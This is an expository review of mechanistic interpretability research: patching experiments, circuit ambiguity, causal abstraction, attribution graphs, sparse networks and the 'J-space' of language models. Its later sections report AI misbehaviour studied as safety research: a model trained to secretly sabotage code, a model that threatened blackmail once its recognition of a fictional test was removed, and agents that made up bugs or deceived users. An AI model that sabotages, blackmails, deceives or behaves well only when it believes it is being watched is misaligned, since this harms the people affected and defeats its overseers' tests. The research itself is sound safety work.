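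In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same thing in several families of models, on ordinary text as well as specially written sentences. The amount of repair varied greatly from one text to another, and sometimes exceeded the original loss. They traced part of the repair to a step near the end of the network that rescales the running total, so that removing one contribution can change the scale of all the others. This part of the repair needs no backup, so not every case of repair is evidence of a backup component.

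As with the yeast genes, the 5% drop correctly measures the overall effect of the loss. Path patching instead measures a head's direct contribution to the output. A researcher who reports only one of these measurements could easily mislead readers about what the Name Movers normally do.

### An interaction that single patches cannot detect

Researchers usually patch one part at a time and then combine the results into an account of the whole circuit. This assumes that a part's effect stays the same when other parts change. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show why single patches may be unable to test this assumption.

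Suppose part A feeds part B, and we can summarise their outputs as two numbers, *a* and *b*. When nobody interferes with B, it responds to A along a straight line:

*b = ma + c*

In the clean run, A's output is *a*₀. Now consider the term

*(a − a₀)(b − ma − c).*

If we patch only A, B responds as usual, so *b* equals *ma + c* and the second bracket is zero. If we patch only B, *a* is still *a*₀, so the first bracket is zero. The term is therefore zero in every experiment that patches one part at a time. We could add any multiple of it to our account of the network without changing any predictions about those experiments.

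For example, let *a*₀ = 1, *m* = 2 and *c* = 0, so *b* is 2 in the clean run. The network's output is *a + b* under mechanism 1, and *a + b* plus the hidden term under mechanism 2.

| Experiment | *a* | *b* | Output of mechanism 1 | Output of mechanism 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A and let B respond | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Patch B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch A and hold B at its clean value | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
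| Patch both | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

The first three experiments alone cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, because changing *b* from 2 to 5 appears to add 3 to the output in both. Once A has changed, the same change to B still adds 3 under mechanism 1 but adds 9 under mechanism 2.

Kadu and colleagues also calculated how much such experiments can miss. A cubic formula in *a* and *b* has ten coefficients, and patching one part at a time determines seven independent combinations of them. This misses three of the ten dimensions of this class of hypotheses, or 30.0%. With five parts there are 56 coefficients, and single patches miss 40 dimensions, or 71.4%.

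These figures apply only to the idealised case in which each part responds linearly to the others. If the response is nonlinear, fewer interactions may go undetected. For one idealised form of softmax, the function that attention uses to divide its weight among positions, no interaction of this polynomial kind can go completely undetected by single patches.

The researchers then examined 185 runs in three trained models, GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Because the parts did not respond exactly along straight lines, single patches could in principle detect every cubic interaction in these runs, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction that the straight-line analysis picks out was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when the researchers patched both parts together than with single patches. These results compare how well the two kinds of experiment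 could detect such an interaction and do not show that the models contain one.

To test whether an effect carries over, Kadu and colleagues returned to the Mary and John example. They measured how much a Name Mover's output affects the answer, changed an S-Inhibition Head, and measured again, which required the two kinds of run in the last two rows of the table. In the median run, the Name Mover's effect changed by an average of only 2.62% of its typical size across the replacements they tried. The largest change within a run had a median of 17.4%.

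A repeat on 24 new prompts met both limits the researchers had set in advance for the size of the change. They still call the result exploratory, because they could not establish whether it differs from the result for heads with no known role in the task. Most of the changes for those heads were too small to distinguish clearly from the computer's rounding errors.

The result is reassuring about one assumption, but it is less surprising than it may look, because the Name Movers are close to the end of the network, where the model adds up the heads' outputs and those outputs have little opportunity to interact. The experiment also held fixed what the Name Mover wrote, so it did not test the main way S-Inhibition Heads matter, which is by changing what the Name Movers attend to and therefore what they write.

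The researchers also could not have got the result from single patches. A cubic formula fitted to those patches predicted the changes with a typical error of 7.45 logits, whereas predicting no change would have given an error of 0.010.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even testing every combination of parts may leave several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. When they treated the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, they found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit that fitted the activations.

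They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed the standard test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds its two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count only 0 as "off", and an AND gate if we count both 0 and 1 as "off". It is probably best described as neither, because the next layer receives the sum. Some of the ambiguity may therefore come from insisting that the neuron be a logic gate.

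The descriptions of the 85 circuits may all be true, just as a cellar can have two pumps that could each keep it dry. But it would be wrong to conclude from finding one sufficient circuit that it is how the network works. Explanations that disagree about the intermediate steps are a more serious problem, because they imply that the network computes different things on the way to its answer.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though not to one. Larger networks may be different, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

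In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the problem in language models. The task was copying, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should produce "D". They varied only how common the tokens were, using four frequency ranges and a mixed sample. For each of these five conditions, they ran an automatic search three times in each of five Pythia models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The search removes connections that seem to make little difference and keeps the rest as a circuit. The runs produced 75 circuits in total.

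The results suggest that the models do not have separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens, even though the circuits for the two looked different and those for rare tokens were larger. Connections found with one range of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core that most of the ranges shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between rare and common tokens without disrupting the computation. Even repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency produced different circuits.

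A failure to find different mechanisms would mean little if the tests could not detect them. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different parts for each rule. Their methods found the difference in these models, but could still have missed very small differences in the Pythia models, or differences between features inside a single part.

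They also found that a common way of testing circuits hides the problem. Many researchers keep all the connections leading out of any part they select, including those the search left out. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

In other cases, different circuits do seem to mean different mechanisms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier studies had found different circuits for this task in the two families. Sun and Toneva made variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, then tested whether a model's activations resembled those of its own variants more than those of another model. On a scale where 1 means no detectable difference, models from the same family averaged 0.73 or 0.92, and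 models from different families averaged 0.13. So comparing circuit diagrams is not enough to decide whether two mechanisms are the same, but further tests can help.

### Misleading directions and misplaced edits

If networks represent features as directions among many activations, as the previous section described, patching a whole head changes too much. Researchers can instead patch only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion that such patching can create.

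Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*. The value of *x* is 1 in sentences about Rome and −1 in sentences about Paris, but no later part of the network uses it. Later parts use *y*, which is 0 in both kinds of sentence. Neither number explains how the network distinguishes the cities, which it must do somewhere else.

Now suppose a researcher patches a sentence about Paris along the diagonal direction, in which *x* and *y* increase together. The Paris sentence has the activation (−1, 0), and a sentence about Rome has (1, 0). The patch makes the Paris activation match the Rome activation along the diagonal only, which moves it to (0, 1). Because *y* is no longer 0, the later parts of the network respond, and the answer may change from "Paris" to "Rome". The researcher would seem to have found where the network represents the city, but the patch has activated a pathway that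 is normally dormant.

The change takes effect by a route the researcher did not intend, as with the damaged gene in T cells. Méloux and colleagues describe the reply that such a direction can still be useful for predicting and controlling the model. That is true, but it doesn't mean that the network uses the direction when nobody intervenes.

Experiments on stored facts revealed another gap between control and explanation. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of patching to find the layers involved in recalling facts, and developed a method for editing facts in a model's weights. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues reported in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the location found by patching did not predict which layer was best to edit. Edits to other layers often worked as well or better, although it had seemed reasonable to edit a fact where patching located it.

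Patching results may still correctly indicate which layers carry the information. An edit may change the answer by altering any stage the information passes through, or by overriding the information later. But the finding shows that successfully editing a layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

### When does a description fit a network?

So far these experiments have been about which parts matter. Researchers also want to know whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The leading account of what this means is *causal abstraction*, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined for causal models in general, and which Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted to neural networks. An algorithm fits a network if there is a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables such that intervening on either has the same result:

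*mapping(network after a patch) = algorithm after the matching change*

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) test a simple algorithm for the task with Mary and John. Its one intermediate variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and the algorithm answers with the other name.

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the giver is B. In "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a book to", the giver is A. If we copy the variable from the sentence about Anna into the one about Mary, the algorithm treats A as the giver and answers "John". To test the network, we replace the corresponding activations in the same way and check whether its answer also changes to "John". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree.

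This is a much stricter test than checking that the two give the same answers. Nothing in the sentence about Mary suggests "John", so the network has to respond correctly to a combination that neither sentence contains. The account also allows a description to leave out detail, just as the total number of signals leaves out which receptors fire.

The definition causes a problem because it allows any mapping. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, *any* algorithm that solves a task fits *any* network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and replace the activations with ones that produce the required output.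 The fit therefore doesn't show that the network runs the algorithm.

They also showed that researchers can find such mappings in practice. They took Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task, and trained a complex mapping for each. The mappings reached 100% accuracy on sentences they had not been trained on. The same algorithm also fitted small trained models that had never learned the task, although less well.

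Simpler mappings gave more sensible results. Linear mappings can rotate the activations to pick out directions, but they cannot do complicated calculations. In the largest model tested, a linear mapping came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training, by which time the model had learned the task.

An obvious response is to allow only linear mappings. This rules out the trivial cases, but it assumes that networks represent the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no large pretrained language model was known at the time to represent a causal variable non-linearly, but researchers had found clearly non-linear representations in small networks that repeat sequences of symbols. If a large model also represented a variable non-linearly, a linear test would miss it.

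Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. Strevens had similar trouble saying when a description groups unlike processes together. Researchers can still usefully compare trained and random networks without a general answer. If a mapping fits a trained network and an equally complex mapping fits a random network just as well, the fit is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. A simple mapping that works only for the trained network is much better evidence.

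### Saying what an experiment can identify

In 2026 several researchers proposed that papers should state more precisely what their interventions can establish. Asiaee proposed that a reported score should be an average over stated sets of inputs and interventions. For example, an algorithm might match a network well when researchers swap 10% of its variables, but badly when they swap half. Readers cannot tell from a single "fidelity" number which kind of match a paper is claiming.

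Joshi and colleagues want researchers to say which explanations their experiments cannot distinguish. They give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, patching one part at a time cannot distinguish Mechanisms 1 and 2 in the table above, but patching two parts together easily can.

Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper called *Position*, ask for a separate section that lists the assumptions behind each causal claim, how to test each assumption, and what would follow if it were false. Their slogan, "Validation is not identification", means that a good test score does not rule out other mechanisms that would have scored as well. They found no such section in the ten papers they reviewed, though six discussed some of their assumptions. They report the same result for 30 papers, but this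 is weaker evidence because the reviewers read only the abstracts and basic details, so they could not have seen a section in the main text.

Lin and Liu list three assumptions about the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. The circuit must include every route by which the model identifies the indirect object, patching must not activate other routes, and the difference between the two names' logits must measure the behaviour well. Wang and colleagues had tested something close to the first assumption and reported that their circuit failed the test. If they had listed their assumptions, it would have been easier to see how that failure limits the explanation.

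Lin and Liu accept that such lists of assumptions may become a formality, and suggest that reviewers check whether the assumptions are substantial. Running the missing experiments would also help where they take little compute. For example, Kadu and colleagues needed only two more runs of the model for each pair of replacement outputs to test whether a Name Mover's effect carries over.

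## Does knowing a network's circuits let us predict its behaviour?

Researchers can often find several circuits that fit the results they already have. A stricter test of a circuit is whether it predicts results that nobody used to find it. Researchers might try to predict

- what happens when someone changes a part of the network,
- what the network does with new inputs of the kind they studied, or
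- what it does in unfamiliar conditions, such as a different kind of text.

People who rely on a network mostly need to know how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions, but most of the evidence is about changes inside the network.

### When both names appear twice

The circuit for finishing the sentence about Mary and John finds the name that appears twice and suppresses it. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that the circuit would have trouble if Mary's name also appeared twice. They tested this by adding a short sentence about Mary before the part where John gives away the drink. GPT-2 small then scored the wrong name higher than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

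This is a good example of a circuit predicting an error that researchers then observed, although it predicted the direction of the change better than the size. If the model relied only on which name was repeated, it would have no basis for choosing between two repeated names and should be wrong about half the time. In 2024 Jatin Nainani and colleagues confirmed that the circuit works on some sentences where the published algorithm should fail, and found an additional mechanism that explains why.

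The same circuit also fails on some ordinary sentences. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso compared three published circuits with the full models and looked for the inputs on which they differed most. Two of the circuits, including the one for Mary and John, differed greatly from the full model even on harmless examples of the original task. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit was an average, so the circuit could still do badly on some sentences.

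### Tracing how a model gets one answer

Wang and colleagues had to choose a task and then work backwards through the heads. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a more general method. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps by which a model gets from one prompt to the next token. There are four stages:

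1. **Replace the neurons.** Train a second network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate what the model's neurons add to its running total. It does this with a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once.
2. **Run one prompt.** Record which features are active. Add an error term for whatever they fail to reproduce, and hold the model's attention fixed.
3. **Measure the connections.** Work out how much each feature contributes to each later one.
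4. **Simplify.** Remove whatever has little influence on the answer, then group similar features by hand and label them.

With attention fixed, the contributions in the third stage simply add up:

*contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two features*

For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the later feature. The later feature becomes active if the contributions it receives add up to more than a threshold.

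The graph describes a version of the model with its neurons replaced, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the original model. They test it by changing features in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as the graph implies.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two main routes to the answer. On one, features for the approximate sizes of the numbers activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. If "near 92" means between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both.

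The route for the last digit includes a *lookup* feature, which responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs a step like this. Suppose a single feature had to detect digits that add up to 5 just by adding a separate contribution from each digit. It would have to respond to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3. Together, these two pairs contain the same digits, in the same positions, as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so their contributions have the same total. A feature that responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must then also respond to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. The network therefore has to recognise particular pairs of digits before it can recognise their sum.

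According to the graph, suppressing a last-digit feature should change the last digit of the answer but not its approximate size, and this is roughly what happened. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, it should have answered 92 when they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the answer of 98.

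Lindsey and colleagues found more interesting evidence in text that has nothing to do with arithmetic problems. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and lists of academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

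Someone who had tested the model only on sums would have had no reason to connect them with journal references. The researchers found the connection by looking at which texts activate the feature, then used what they knew about addition to predict how a change would affect the year. But they could not explain how the model detects that a reference calls for addition, so they could not have listed in advance all the kinds of text in which the feature matters.

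Asking the model how it had got 95 would not have helped. When the researchers did so, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph shows no such procedure.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Language models produce one token at a time, and the researchers had expected this one not to prepare for the rhyme until it reached the last word.

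If these features represent candidates for the last word, changing them at the line break should change how the line ends. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit". They then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, whatever the poems were about. The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases, usually after wording that led up to it. In the rabbit couplet, making the same kind of change anywhere other than the line break did not affect the last word.

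Testing 25 poems is better than testing a single couplet, because the researchers did not choose poems in which they already knew the method worked. The test still supports only a prediction about what happens after an internal change. The researchers found features for a planned word in about half the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features. Knowing about this mechanism does not yet let someone predict which explanation applies to a new poem.

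### How far can we trust the graphs?

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, which they describe as existence proofs. The examples therefore show that some mechanisms can be traced, but not how the model typically produces an answer.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the method works in general, mostly on a smaller model with 18 layers:

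- When they replaced all the neurons with features and made no correction for errors, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of prompts. They had left out the prompts with the most predictable answers.
- They compared the influence of one feature on another, according to the graph, with what happened when they ablated the first feature. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement.
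- One layer after a change, the corrected replacement and the original model had responded in fairly similar ways. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

The correlation is good evidence that the graphs help researchers choose experiments. The growing differences are a more serious problem for prediction, because a change may have to pass through many layers before it affects the answer.

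Some of the checks are also weaker than they look. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold the model's layers fixed up to a chosen point, so any direct effects before that point are bound to match the graph. They therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's final output.

The graphs also don't show why attention moves information from one place to another. In one example, Claude completes a sentence with the opposite of "small". The step from "opposite" to "large" seems to work mainly by changing what the model attends to, so the graph cannot show it.

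A transcoder can reproduce a network's behaviour through a different mechanism from the network's own. In *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers built a small logical network with a known mechanism and trained a transcoder on it. The transcoder replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits. Training encouraged this because it penalises a transcoder for using many active features, and one-step circuits need fewer. Anthropic also published a small demonstration of unfaithful transcoders in July 2025.

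Suppose A activates B and B activates C, but the graph shows A activating C directly. The graph would correctly predict what happens to C when someone removes A, but would wrongly imply that removing B has no effect on C. Researchers therefore have to test the steps in between.

Other groups have been able to check the method. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several have written their own versions, which work on open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

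### Networks with fewer connections

Attribution graphs are meant to simplify a network after training, whereas OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes training a network to be simpler from the start. The researchers took a design similar to GPT-2's and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

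For one task, the network had to close a piece of quoted text in a computer program with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers removed as much of the network as they could while it still performed the task. The remaining circuit has four steps:

1. It records single and double quotation marks in different places.
2. Two neurons turn this into two signals, one for whether there is a quotation mark and one for its type.
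3. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
4. The network predicts a closing mark of that type.

The circuit still performed the task after the researchers deleted the rest of the network, and the network failed at the task when they deleted only the circuit's connections. The circuit is therefore sufficient and necessary for the task on the examples they used. Unlike an attribution graph, it is also small enough for a person to follow every connection.

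*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Leo Gao and colleagues, also uses a circuit to predict mistakes. The network has to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit does this partly by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Adding text without brackets lowers this average, so the network should mistake a long enough nested list for a simple one. The researchers tried longer lists and found this error. Like the sentences in which Mary appears twice, these lists differed in a specific way from the inputs used to find the circuit, and the researchers could tell from the circuit which difference would matter.

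Setting more weights to zero in a sparse network of a given size makes its circuits simpler but the network less capable. Larger sparse networks can have both simpler circuits and better performance, but they are inefficient to train and run. OpenAI's sparse networks are much smaller than leading models, and much of what they compute remains unexplained. For more complicated tasks, such as keeping track of a variable's type, the researchers have only partial explanations, but these still help predict what the network will do.

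These circuits also may not show how ordinary networks work, since a network with few connections may solve a task differently from one with many. OpenAI hopes eventually to extract sparse circuits from existing models, which would avoid this problem.

### Proving how well a network must do

Testing a network on new inputs always leaves some inputs untried. For a small network, researchers can sometimes use its mechanism to prove how well the network performs on all inputs.

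Suppose a network reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. Someone could prove that the network is right by trying every list, but the number grows quickly as the lists get longer. Now suppose that an attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof could then have two main parts:

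- For each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, show that the larger one gets enough extra attention.
- For each of the 64 numbers, show that attending to it raises its score above the others by enough.

If both hold with enough room for error, the network is right about every list, including those nobody has tried.

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues developed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a list and compared 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it led to higher guaranteed accuracy.

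The main obstacle was "structureless" errors, the many small irregularities in real weights that do not follow the simple account. In practice, these may mostly cancel out, but a proof that ignores their details has to allow for the worst case, in which they all push towards the wrong answer. The guaranteed accuracy can then be far below the actual accuracy. The problem gets worse as errors pass through more parts of a network, which makes it hard to extend the method to large models.

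A proof of this kind is the strongest possible prediction about new inputs of a specified type. It also gives a measure of understanding that does not depend on whether an explanation sounds plausible. But it does not cover inputs outside the specified set. A proof about a language model would also require a precise definition of a correct answer, which is easy to give when the task is to find the largest of four numbers but not for most conversations.

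### Words that a model could say

In July 2026 Anthropic published a different kind of result about larger models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns of activation that make a model likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They call their method the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical term for a table of rates of change. At each layer, it measures

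*J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ small change in this layer)*

over a thousand texts. The final layer determines which token the model produces, so J can be used to find a direction among the activations for each token. Averaging over many texts picks out the general tendency to say a word, not a use of the word that is peculiar to one text.

Only about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. The researchers call the activations that such small combinations can produce the *J-space*. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. The claim that the model holds intermediate results in the J-space leads to predictions, although it does not specify each step of a computation as a circuit would.

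For example, a model asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has must first identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. If the model holds this intermediate result in the J-space, changing it there should change the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of activation along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and changed nothing else, the answer went from 8 to 6.

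They repeated this with 50 questions that required an intermediate step, choosing the replacements at random from the same category. The new answer became the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Similar changes altered the planned rhyme in a poem, which supports the earlier finding with a different method and a newer model.

If many parts of the model use the same intermediate result, changing that result should also correctly change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The researchers then tried 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers.

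| Test | Trials in which the expected answer came first |
|---|---|
| Ordinary exchange | 76 of 192 (40%) |
| Exchange at double strength | 101 of 192 (53%) |

These results are well above chance, but the predictions failed about half the time even at double strength. Gurnee and colleagues found that the failures were mostly cases where the original word was only weakly present in the J-space. Measuring how strongly a word is present before the exchange therefore helps predict whether the exchange will work. Exchanges worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because the model processes small numbers somewhere else or represents them in a way that does not match single words.

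The researchers also tested whether exchanging the rest of the activations would work as well. They used another method to find the pattern that represents an intermediate result, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Exchanging the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part, although the outside part was much larger. When they exchanged the outside part but kept the J-space fixed, the 28% fell to 6%, so most of the outside part's effect also depended on the J-space.

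### Which tasks depend on the J-space?

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a *global workspace* from neuroscience. On this theory, most brain activity is automatic, and a small shared workspace makes some information available for reasoning and speech. If the J-space is such a workspace, removing it should impair flexible reasoning more than routine skills.

In one test, researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when its task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The J-space representation of the passage's language therefore matters for only some of the tasks that depend on that language.

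They also removed the most active J-space directions throughout the text. The model could still classify the sentiment of a sentence and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions that need an intermediate step fell to near zero. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

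The most unusual prediction was that if a model uses the same representations to reason silently and to speak, teaching it what to say about a situation might change how it behaves when nobody asks. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks and trained it to reflect on the ethical principles involved, but did not train it to behave differently in the tasks themselves. They then tested it without interruptions on two sets of tasks, where lower scores are better. In one set, an agent had made up a software bug, and in the other, its instructions told it to deceive the user.

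| Model | Made-up bugs | Deceptive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| After training, with directions for ethical words removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

This is stronger evidence than another exchange of words, because the account predicted how a new training method would affect behaviour that the training had not covered. Removing the directions for words such as "honest" and "ethical" undid most of the improvement on the made-up bugs and about half of the improvement on the deceptive instructions. Removing them also worsened the untrained model's score on deceptive instructions, raising it to 0.48, so part of that effect is unrelated to the new training.

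*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, agrees that the hypothesis made useful predictions but warns against reading too much into analysis done after the results are known. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, add that Anthropic was still revising its paper while they wrote their commentary, partly in response to their questions. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell which predictions came before the experiments. Another invited commentary reproduced some of the findings on an open model, while a LessWrong post about the *J-Lens* reports a failed attempt on GPT-2. GPT-2 is far smaller and older than the models Anthropic studied, so both results could be correct.

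Gurnee and colleagues say they have no way to predict whether a model will use the J-space for an arbitrary task. They can explain the results for naming a language and continuing a passage, where the difference between flexible and routine tasks is fairly clear, but many tasks of practical interest are harder to classify. As with drugs, a prediction about a new case depends on knowing whether the same mechanism operates there.

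### What should interpretability aim for?

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they should try to explain. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish six approaches to the field. Two of these, ambitious and pragmatic interpretability, are the main sides in this dispute.

The ambitious approach seeks a complete account of a network's mechanism. OpenAI argues that such an account would need fewer assumptions and deserve more confidence than a model's own explanation of its reasoning, but calls its own work "a very ambitious bet". To succeed, researchers would have to replace large parts of a model with their description of those parts and find that it still behaved the same way, even on inputs chosen to expose mistakes. They have come close to this for networks that add numbers or find the largest of several numbers, and for single tasks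 in sparse networks, but nobody has done it for a leading language model.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team now takes the pragmatic approach, judging methods by whether they help with a specific problem. Researchers choose a measurable task that resembles the real problem, such as finding a harmful goal that colleagues have deliberately trained into a model, and see which method does best. A method succeeds if it beats simpler alternatives and still works on cases that weren't used to develop it.

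There is some evidence that knowing a network's internals helps predict its behaviour. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model trained to sabotage code. Even when its answers to ordinary requests looked harmless, its J-space contained words such as "secretly" and "fraud", which were absent from the J-space of an unmodified model. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a chance to blackmail an executive. It never did, but its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these and similar words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour in the test may therefore have depended partly on recognising that the situation was not real.

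Even without a full account of the mechanism, this gives us reason to doubt that the model would behave as well in a real situation. It does not show how often the model would blackmail anyone. Simpler methods may provide some of the same benefit. Gurnee and colleagues found that the *logit lens*, an older way of reading words from activations, reveals much of the same structure, though less reliably.

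Joshi and colleagues accept that usefulness matters but think researchers also need to say when a success should carry over to new conditions. In their examples, a method accurately identifies a property from a model's activations, but changing those activations does not reliably change the model's behaviour. The objection seems right, since a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. But a pragmatist can reply that a partial explanation may be enough to identify the relevant conditions, and that waiting for a complete one would mean having no internal checks.

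Failing to find a problem is much weaker evidence than finding one. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their graphs showed no sign of danger in a model, we should be only slightly reassured, because the method would quite probably have missed any danger there was.

Other critics doubt that large networks have mechanisms simple enough for anyone to understand. The AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that it may be impossible to compress an enormous model into an explanation that a person can grasp, and recommends studying broad patterns of activation instead of building explanations up from small parts. To support this view, critics would have to show that short explanations continue to leave out important behaviour even as methods improve.

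Attribution graphs give them some support. Lindsey and colleagues write that describing a model faithfully seems to require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". Ameisen and colleagues use a prompt that asks a model to complete an acronym to show how much is left out of shorter graphs. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important parts comes from features in the graph rather than from errors or parts the researchers removed.

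| Parts in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The smallest graph is the easiest to read, but it covers only a single token of a single answer and leaves out over 40% of the input. Even graphs that are complete enough to be useful can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says tools such as attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", and introduces a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences.

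This evidence does not fully support the critics' conclusion. A long list of causes can contain a short mechanism that matters for a particular question. For example, the lookup features matter for the last digit of a sum. The same features worked in journal references, so explaining them once helped to explain several behaviours. Part of the complexity may come from the transcoder or from how companies train their models, since OpenAI's sparse networks perform simple tasks with much smaller circuits. But nobody has shown that short mechanisms like this explain most of what a large model does. The best available figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku is still that Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for a quarter of prompts.
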